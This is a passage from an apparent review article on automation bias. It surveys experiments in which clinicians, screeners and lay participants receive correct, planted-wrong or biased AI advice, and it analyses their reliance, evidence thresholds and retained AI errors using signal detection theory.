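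Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. If the scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three altered ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The loss may have been greater still among physicians who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

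The result does not show that the course was useless. All the physicians had taken it, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial provides no evidence of how untrained physicians would have done. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the physicians who received three wrong recommendations out of six did worse than they would have alone, or whether the three sound ones made up for the damage.

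### Mistakes the physician would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often a doctor and an AI independently make the same mistake. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by language models, using cases chosen for their difficulty. A diagnostic assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o followed every conversation. The doctor could see its suggestions in 140 randomly assigned consultations, and they were hidden in the other 120.

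The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors saw it and 47 of those where they didn't, and the researchers had planted none of these errors.

| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when visible | Matched it when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors who saw the wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time (the simple overreliance rate), but doctors who had not seen it did so 40% of the time. Some sets of symptoms evidently mislead both doctors and language models. After adjustment, seeing the suggestion raised the rate of shared errors by 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to +37). This best estimate is a substantial effect, but the study was too small to establish that the assistant caused any extra errors.

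Seeing the AI's suggestions raised the doctors' agreement with it by 18 points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. Agreement with the right suggestions had less room to rise, because the doctors already agreed with most of them without seeing them, so the similar increases don't show that they followed the AI indiscriminately. On balance the doctors benefited, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. Their first diagnosis was right 47.8% of the time without it and 57.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

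One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The doctors who worked without the assistant had no reference sources to consult, so the gain over ordinary practice might be smaller than the measured gain.

### Dangerous doses

Practitioners did much better in a study where the errors were extreme. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined each patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, which the researchers had invented, and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they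 would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because they gave far too much or far too little. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues' headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

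The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look back at the monitor or chart any more than usual. The eye tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians. Since they had just examined the patient and settled on a dose, they may have recognised the AI's figure as wrong without needing to check again. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to persuade each physician to accept the AI's dose. Two physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the dangerous dose.

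The study probably overstates how well physicians would catch errors at work. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses may have raised the stopping rate. The physicians were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients during treatment. Asking physicians whether to stop a treatment also strongly prompts them to consider whether it is dangerous. Even so, they would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

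### Biased recommendations in hiring

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments outside medicine. More than 500 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations, some with advice from a simulated AI. The paper does not describe the participants as recruiters, so the results may not carry over to people who screen applications for a living.

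The biased AI versions recommended candidates by race alone. Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7%. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time, and when it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. Participants followed the bias about equally whether or not it matched common stereotypes about race and occupation.

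A hiring decision has no agreed right answer, unlike a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm. If two applicants are equally qualified, choosing the one the AI recommends does not lower the quality of the decision, and someone looking at that case alone would find nothing to correct. The discrimination appears only across many decisions. An overreliance rate cannot measure it, and a careful reviewer who handles a few applications a week might never notice it. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that requiring a human in the loop is not enough.

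### How much correct advice helps

Professionals who are willing to change their minds can be misled by wrong advice, but they can also benefit from right advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured both effects in 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, the staff who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. Each participant got three examinations of an arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. They first said whether each image showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its verdict with a confidence percentage. The AI was a real model that had done well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

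| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right, before and after its advice | Accuracy when it was wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Correct advice helped both groups more than incorrect advice hurt them. Before seeing the advice, both groups did better on the cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so the AI and the people had partly different weaknesses. The test conditions were poor, however. Participants averaged about 52% before they saw the AI's output, and guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%. More than 40% used a mobile phone, where a hairline fracture is hard to see.

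Physicians gained more from advice in a trial about a single patient. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. After answering each question, the physicians got advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. Average scores rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

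These physicians were willing to revise a first answer, but the trial cannot show how well they would have rejected a bad recommendation. GPT-4 correctly recommended sending the patient to the emergency department, which only 12% of them had chosen on their own. Most had preferred a stress test within two or three days. When Goh and colleagues put the same question to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. A physician shown that answer would have seen the AI confirm a mistake. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the questions.

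Access to good advice does not always improve performance much. In an earlier trial by Goh and others, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored 76%, those with only the usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

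### What a planted error measures

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond when an AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in their main set, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations that one group received. These rates are high because an experiment with one error in a thousand cases would need an enormous number of cases to measure the effect of errors. In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again planted errors in three of six cases, using advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

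The response and the error rate together determine whether advice helps. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × gain from right advice − *e* × loss from wrong advice

The students in Rainey and colleagues' study gained 13.0 points of accuracy from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice. Their AI was wrong in 43% of cases, so the average gain works out to about 3 points. If it had been wrong in 5% of cases, the gain would have been about 12. The advice would have lowered their average accuracy only if the AI had been wrong more than 57% of the time.

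This calculation assumes that people respond to an error in the same way however rare errors are. That is doubtful, because people can become complacent when errors are rare. It also gives every error the same weight, although one missed cancer can matter more than several needless follow-up appointments.

Studies that use an AI's real errors do not necessarily reflect its error rate better than studies that use invented ones. Cusacovich and colleagues used the assistant's own mistakes, but the assistant was wrong in more than a third of consultations, partly because they had picked hard cases. It also ran on GPT-4o, which is several generations behind current models. Invented errors can also be less convincing than real ones. An absurd dose is easier to reject than a plausible diagnosis that the AI reached from the same misleading symptoms as the physician.

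There is little evidence from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that machines had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The acceptance rate was far lower than for mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks have little in common.

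*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a more recent trial, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and did barely better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely but doesn't rule out overreliance, because a few accepted errors would hardly change the notes overall.

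### How far expertise protects

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many cases correctly as inexperienced ones when the AI's advice was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also swayed more when the AI suggested too high a category, with an average bias score of 4.0 compared with 1.2 for the very experienced group. But that group had only five people, and they still misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong advice.

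When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, at around 80%. A hospital that tracked only its radiologists' accuracy with a reliable AI would therefore see little difference between novices and experts, though the difference would matter in the few cases where the AI failed.

Experts might resist wrong advice because they more often know the right answer, or because they are more willing to stand by their answer. Dratsch and colleagues did not record participants' answers before they saw the advice, so their results cannot separate these explanations. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years of experience on average, to judge whether skin lesions in 24 sets of images were benign or malignant, before and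 after seeing an AI's advice.

When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%), so strict overreliance was only 14%. But they also ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them, switching in just 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, the AI led them to correct 139 errors and abandon 82 right answers, a net gain of 57 in more than 5,000 decisions, or about 1%.

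More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI. This would protect them from its mistakes, but they would also miss its corrections. Psychologists call a general tendency to reject a computer's advice "algorithm aversion". An August 2026 article in Medical Economics describes it as strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Someone who ignores every recommendation has an overreliance rate of zero, even if they are bad at spotting errors.

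The dermatologists gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and so did the intensive care physicians who stopped most of the dangerous doses. The radiologists and physicians who did badly with planted errors were not required to answer first. This difference in timing could explain some of what looks like a difference in expertise or specialty, though the tasks and the errors also differed.

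Comparisons of junior and senior staff are weaker evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice than they first appear. In Rainey and colleagues' study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers, but these figures average the accuracy on each examination, and some examinations had very few answers. Pooling all the answers gives losses of about 6 and 4 points. The qualified group's figure after the AI's wrong verdict is based on only 39 decisions. However, students said more often than qualified staff that the verdict had changed their minds (33% compared with 19%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

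Weaker practitioners may also have more to gain from AI advice. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, the assistant appeared to raise accuracy by 35 points among the doctors who did worst without it, and to make no clear difference among those who did best. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the researchers ranked doctors by their unassisted results in the same experiment, so a doctor who was merely unlucky in those consultations would seem to improve with the AI. The estimates are still consistent with a meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues (cited by Küper and colleagues), in which clinicians at every level benefited from AI and the least experienced benefited most.

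In intensive care, junior doctors compensated for inexperience by asking for help. They stopped 79% of unsafe AI recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. Including those requests, juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. These combined figures count every referral as a stopped dose, but Festor and colleagues did not test what the senior colleague would have decided. Seniors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe doses themselves, so some of the referred ones would probably have gone ahead too.

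## How recommendations shift the standard of evidence

The British screening readers who missed more cancers when using AI may have searched less closely, or they may have required stronger evidence before calling a woman back. A count of accepted recommendations can't distinguish a change in ability from a change in the evidence threshold, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

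### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use the theory for yes-or-no judgements on imperfect evidence. Take a fingerprint examiner who compares a print from a crime scene with a suspect's. Two prints from one finger can look different, and prints from different fingers can look alike, so she has to decide how much similarity is enough to declare a match. Her hit rate, H, is the share of same-finger pairs that she calls a match. Her false alarm rate, F, is the share of different-finger pairs that she wrongly calls a match. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to turn these rates into two measures:

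sensitivity: d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so Z(0.50) is 0. 10% of it lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations left of the middle, so Z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity is how well the examiner can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and it is 0 if she can't. The criterion is her evidence threshold. It is 0 if she favours neither answer, positive if she leans towards "no match" and negative if she leans towards "match".

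Suppose an expert has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. Her sensitivity (d') is 1.53 and her criterion (c) is 0.51, so she is fairly cautious. Then she starts working with an AI, and her criterion falls by 0.2 while her sensitivity stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 67.5% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 14% |
| Hit rate ÷ false alarm rate | 6.0 | 4.8 |
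| Accuracy if half of the pairs match | 75% | 77% |
| Accuracy if one pair in ten matches | 87% | 84% |

She now declares more matches, both correct and incorrect, but is no better at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones. Each match she declares is therefore weaker evidence than before that the pair really matches. Her accuracy can rise or fall, depending on how many of the pairs really match.

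The two measures are independent only if the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve and both curves have the same spread, which may not be true of real data. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (2019), researchers told professional screeners to be readier to call a bag suspicious. This instruction should have changed only the screeners' threshold, but their measured d' also fell.

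### The word-puzzle experiment

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test whether an AI's recommendations change the evidence threshold. They were interested in forensic work, but their participants were 290 British volunteers recruited online. Each participant did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. In each puzzle, they judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some chosen to mislead.

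The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation: one saw it alone, one saw it with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and one had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. The researchers prepared the AI's output in advance using GPT-4, so that it was right 70% of the time.

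The groups did not differ detectably in overall accuracy or d', but they did differ in criterion, the standard of evidence people applied. The estimated criterion for people without AI was 1.16, which is very cautious, and the statistical model also estimated how far each kind of help shifted it.

| Help | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 (p = 0.002) |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 (p < 0.001) |
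| Recommendation and exploration tool | −0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (p = 0.137) |

People said yes more readily when they saw a recommendation, and most readily when it came with an explanation. Those who saw only evidence stayed close to the control group, though the estimate does not rule out a small fall. They also took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds a puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

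The threshold kept falling during the session for people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation. It did not shift detectably in the control group, which got the same feedback on its first ten puzzles, so practice alone probably did not cause the fall.

Ten puzzles per phase is very few for these measures. If five of them contained the theme, each of those five answers would change a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Someone who misses all five has a hit rate of 0, for which Z has no finite value, so researchers have to substitute another number. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) describes a common correction that would replace the 0 with 10%. Very cautious participants' scores would often need such corrections.

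### A lower standard or a few copied answers

Benk and Miller interpret the fall in c as a lower standard of evidence. But c is calculated only from people's answers, and occasionally copying the AI would also change it. Suppose the AI was right on 70% of the puzzles with the theme and 70% of those without it. It would have said yes far more often than the cautious participants did. A participant as good at the task as this AI, with the control group's criterion, could copy the AI on one puzzle in ten and judge the rest by her own unchanged standard. Her c would fall by about 0.18, nearly the whole effect of the plain recommendation. Her d' would fall by only about 0.09, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

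This calculation depends on how often the AI answered yes, which the paper does not report. An AI that answered yes less often would help to test the idea, because people who copy it should end up with a higher threshold.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a similar study. Three Swedish breast radiologists judged 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The AI's threshold was high because an earlier study had set it to flag healthy women as rarely as radiologists do in ordinary screening. The two measures can be calculated from the counts in the paper.

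| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% | −0.22 | 1.33 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 0.63 | 2.25 |

With the AI, the radiologists' evidence threshold rose about halfway to the AI's. They also became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, though they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI and caught only 16 that they had missed without it. The AI session always came second, and the radiologists' starting threshold was unusually low. Without the AI, they flagged a third of the healthy women, whereas the original screening had called back fewer than 2% of the same women. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that recommendations lower the evidence threshold. It fits better with people moving towards the AI's threshold, whether that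 is higher or lower than their own.

A single system can lower the standard of evidence for some judgements and raise it for others. Police fingerprint software ranks candidate prints by similarity. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which examiners made more false matches near the top of the list and missed more true matches further down.

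### When a lower threshold is better

A lower threshold can be an improvement, especially when people start out as cautious as Benk and Miller's participants. At a criterion of 1.16, someone with the AI's ability would find only 26% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of those that were absent. Lowering the criterion by 0.34, the largest shift in the experiment, would raise these rates to 38% and 9%. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, accuracy would rise from 61% to 65%, and a neutral criterion would bring it to 70%. If missing a theme is as bad as wrongly reporting one, the recommendations moved people in the right direction, but not far enough.

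In forensic work, false matches and missed matches are not equally bad. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, Thompson (2023) fitted a signal detection model to a large accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold they used, examiners were about 500 times as likely to declare a match when two prints came from the same finger as when they came from different ones. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation would cut that ratio to about 250, because true matches would become only slightly more common while false matches, which start out extremely rare, would increase by a much larger proportion.

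Thompson then built a simple model of a legal system in which convicting an innocent person was ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The highest threshold he tried gave the best overall results when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the lowest did when 90% were. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, the best threshold was close to the one examiners already used. So even with a heavy penalty for false convictions, a lower threshold can produce better verdicts overall, although it exposes every innocent suspect to a greater risk of conviction.

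Thompson was concerned with examiners who hear about a confession or other evidence that has no bearing on the prints, and the model contains no AI. But it suggests a further problem with AI recommendations. Thompson warns that jurors may count a confession twice if it also influenced the examiner, because they take her match for independent evidence. Similarly, a court that hears that both the software and the examiner found a match may not realise that the first finding influenced the second. If the examiner's threshold has shifted without anyone noticing, the court can't allow for it.

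### Whether experts' thresholds shift too

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their "experts" were lay people who knew more about the task. These people were better at detecting themes but no more or less cautious than others. Similar caution does not show that the AI moved their threshold equally far. Showing that would require comparing the size of the shift between people with more and less knowledge, which the researchers do not report.

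*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) did make that comparison. In the study, 30 certified airport screeners and 30 students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group could use an automatic aid that always raised an alarm when a weapon was present, but sometimes raised one for a harmless bag or pointed to the wrong object.

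| | c without aid | c with aid | d' without aid | d' with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 0.43 | 0.17 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Students | 0.63 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.49 |

The aid lowered the criterion in both groups, and the difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance. This result supports Benk and Miller's conclusion better than their own data do, but the study had only 15 people in each cell and could have missed a moderate difference. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never switched it on.

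For the screeners, the averages correspond to finding roughly 84% of weapons instead of 76%, and stopping 9% of harmless bags instead of 6%. An airport might well accept that trade, but weapons are far rarer in real luggage than in the experiment, so nearly all the extra bags screeners stopped would be harmless.

Practitioners may also start from a different threshold than lay people. Robson and colleagues gave 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices difficult pairs of prints. The examiners recognised 77% of the true matches and the novices 70%, but the examiners wrongly declared a match for only 12% of the non-matching pairs, compared with 52% for the novices. The examiners' criterion was therefore 0.22 and the novices' −0.29, where zero is neutral. If people move towards the AI's threshold, a system with a neutral one would make examiners readier to declare a match and novices less ready.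 The effect on examiners could therefore be the opposite of the effect found in an experiment on novices.

### Judging faces with AI or human guidance

Pearson and colleagues tested whether the same recommendation would have a different effect if it came from a person, which the experiments above did not. They showed 295 online participants 80 faces, half of them real and half computer-generated, and asked which were which. Each face came with a prediction that the researchers had made up, and they attributed it to human experts for some participants and to an algorithm for the others. Only half of the predictions were correct.

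Whether the guidance came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference. Participants were right 66% of the time with AI guidance and 67% with human guidance, and people in an earlier study without guidance had also scored 67%. The guidance still influenced participants. Across both groups, they classified 76% of faces correctly when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the influence did not show in overall accuracy.

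Sensitivity was also similar, with a d' of 0.87 for AI guidance and 0.94 for human guidance. But it was lower among people with less negative attitudes to AI. Each point less negative on a five-point attitude scale went with a d' about 0.15 lower overall, and 0.19 lower among those who had AI guidance. The researchers found no significant relationship among those who had human guidance.

In Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, the lead researcher says AI tools may be "uniquely placed to engender biases in humans". The evidence for this is thin, since people followed AI and human guidance about equally. The correlation between attitudes and performance was significant in only one group, which does not establish that the groups differ. The correlation also can't show that participants' attitudes made them worse at the task, especially since they filled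 in the attitude questionnaire afterwards.

Unlike the criterion in the word puzzles, c in this study measures a leaning towards the guidance, whichever answer it favours. This is because Pearson and colleagues define a hit as a correct answer after right guidance, and a false alarm as a wrong answer after wrong guidance. They interpret their average c of −0.28 as a leaning towards the answer "real", but it can't show whether the AI changed how much evidence people needed before calling a face real. People who viewed AI more favourably had a lower d', which could mean that they were worse at judging faces or just readier to copy guidance that was no better than chance.

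*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the AI's output, treating oversight as the detection of the AI's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with ten existing datasets, ranging from skin cancer diagnoses to fake hotel reviews, and counts switching to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it as a "yes" response. On average, people switched in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d' of only about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to accept either.

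Whether people should have been less reluctant to accept the AI's advice depends on how good the AI was. For the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so accepting more of its advice would have helped even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes. For a set of book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their criterion for accepting advice was already close to neutral, so to improve by much they would have had to get much better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

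## How an AI's errors persist in people's judgement after it is removed

People who move towards an AI's evidence threshold while it advises them may keep the new threshold when the advice stops. To detect this bias transfer, researchers have to remove the AI and look for its particular errors in people's unaided judgements, because a general drop in accuracy could just reflect lost skill.

### The two-phase method

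Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran an experiment of this kind with an invented disease, Lindsay syndrome. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive (the rule assumed below), and half learned the opposite. They practised on 12 samples and had to get at least five of the last six right.

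In the first phase, one group saw a label reading "positive" or "negative" above each picture, supposedly from an AI. A control group saw the same pictures without labels. The AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark cells, which it always called positive although the rule made them negative. In the first two experiments, these critical samples made up ten of the phase's 60, so the AI was right 83% of the time.

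In the second phase, the AI was off. If people who had worked with it still called the critical samples positive more often than the control group did, that would show its error had persisted. The researchers also added samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labelled, to test whether the error spread to new cases.

The first experiment had only the first phase. Among 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified 2.2 of the ten critical samples on average, compared with 0.7 in the control group. The other two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, included both phases. In the third, everyone worked both with and without the AI, but one group started with it and the other without it.

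| Experiment and group | Critical samples misclassified, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: with AI, then alone (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| 2: alone throughout (99) | 6% | 5% |
| 3: with AI, then alone (98) | 37% | 33% |
| 3: alone, then with AI (99) | 7% | 37% |

People made few mistakes on the other kinds of sample, at most 5% in any group, so those who had used the AI were repeating its particular mistake rather than being careless in general.

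In the second experiment, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was on, and 13 of those points remained after it was turned off. In the third, the fall from 37% to 33% could easily be due to chance. That experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so tiredness might account for some of the later errors, but probably not many, because the people who worked alone throughout the second experiment got no worse.

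Doing the task alone first didn't protect people from the AI's errors, although the researchers had expected it to. The 99 people who started alone classified 93% of the critical samples correctly, so they clearly knew how to do it. Once they began using the AI, they made as many errors as people who had used it from the start.

The error also spread to the ambiguous samples. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI called 58% of them positive, compared with 43% in the control group. In the third, people who had already used the AI called 74% positive, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it.

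People probably varied widely around these averages. If everyone in the third experiment had been equally likely to make the AI's error after the AI was turned off, individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, but the actual figure was 38. Some people probably adopted the error almost completely, while many others ignored it. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was evidently not enough to prevent this, since 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed some.

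### Why the error might stay

People may have kept making the AI's errors because they learned a wrong rule from repeatedly seeing the same pairings of samples and labels. The AI's labels were consistent with a lower threshold, since it called every sample with at least 40% dark cells positive and every sample with 30% or less negative. Someone who learned that pattern would misclassify the critical samples, call the ambiguous ones positive and get the rest right, which is roughly what happened. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI also misclassified 5% of the samples with 30% dark cells, whereas people who had not yet used it almost never did. They can't have copied these errors from the AI, which always labelled those samples correctly, but they could have made them by learning its threshold only approximately.

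People may instead have learned that the disease was common, because the AI called 40 of the 60 samples positive. Someone who believes this should call more close cases positive, even if they learned nothing about the AI's threshold. Testing an AI that erred equally in both directions, and so called half of the samples positive, would help to separate the two explanations.

The labels may also have served as feedback. If a participant judges a sample to be mostly light, but an AI that has been right about all the easy samples labels it positive, she might reasonably conclude that she misjudged the proportions. If so, people who think the AI is accurate should absorb more of its errors. In the first two experiments, people who made more errors on the critical samples did rate the AI as more accurate, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.61. In the third, the correlation was close to zero. Participants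 rated the AI at the end, so those who had followed it may have rated it highly to justify doing so. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides better support, because people who were warned about AI errors absorbed fewer of them.

People could also keep repeating the AI's errors because they want to stay consistent. Someone who has called ten critical samples positive may call the eleventh positive out of habit, or to avoid admitting that the earlier answers were wrong. The 2023 experiments can't rule this out, because people who followed the AI also gave the wrong answers themselves. Researchers could test it by having some participants watch the AI classify samples without giving answers of their own.

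Vicente and Matute also considered that people who had stopped looking closely at the samples may have needed time to start again. If so, their errors should have faded as they got used to working alone. In the third experiment, the error rate did not fall detectably between the first and second halves of the unaided phase, which favours the explanation that people had learned the AI's errors over the explanation that their attention was slow to return.

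### How an AI can enlarge a small human bias

Biased AI systems often get their biases from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of studies, with 1,401 online participants, that followed one bias from people to an AI and back to other people. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

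The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad. The bias grew because people's answers were noisy, matching the true average only 63% of the time. When a network can't predict an answer well from the picture, it scores better by choosing the more common answer more often. The researchers tested this with two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% "sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the answers were otherwise correct, but when they were random, it had no pattern to learn and classified every group as sad.

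Another 50 people did the task alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In 300 more trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own, which they did in about a third of disagreements. More importantly, the share of "sad" first answers rose from 51% in the first block of 50 trials to 61% in the last. People gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same face, so they could not have been copying it.

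A comparison group saw other people's answers instead of the AI's, and its bias did not detectably increase. But the human answers were less biased than the AI's (55% "sad", compared with 65%), so participants had less bias to pick up. The researchers ran two more groups with the labels swapped, to separate the effect of the answers from that of believing they came from an AI. The table gives the average rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points, compared with working alone.

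| Where the answers came from | Participants believed it was an AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Both the partner's answers and its label as human or AI contributed to the bias over time. People absorb bias even from a partner they believe to be human if that partner's answers are biased enough. In the face-judging experiment by Pearson and colleagues, by contrast, the label made no detectable difference. The guidance in that experiment did not consistently favour one answer, so participants had no systematic error to learn.

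In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was going to the right. They worked in varying order with three algorithms: one that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made large random errors. People again answered before seeing the algorithm's answer. With the biased algorithm, their estimates were about 2 points higher than when they worked alone, less than a tenth of the algorithm's error. In a follow-up, another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their average bias reached 5 points and grew from block to block.

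The accurate algorithm improved people's judgement. Their average error fell from 15.0 points when they worked alone to 13.5, and in a longer follow-up it fell by 3.6 points. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers' measures showed about equal influence from both. A practitioner may therefore be a poor judge of whether an AI has biased her.

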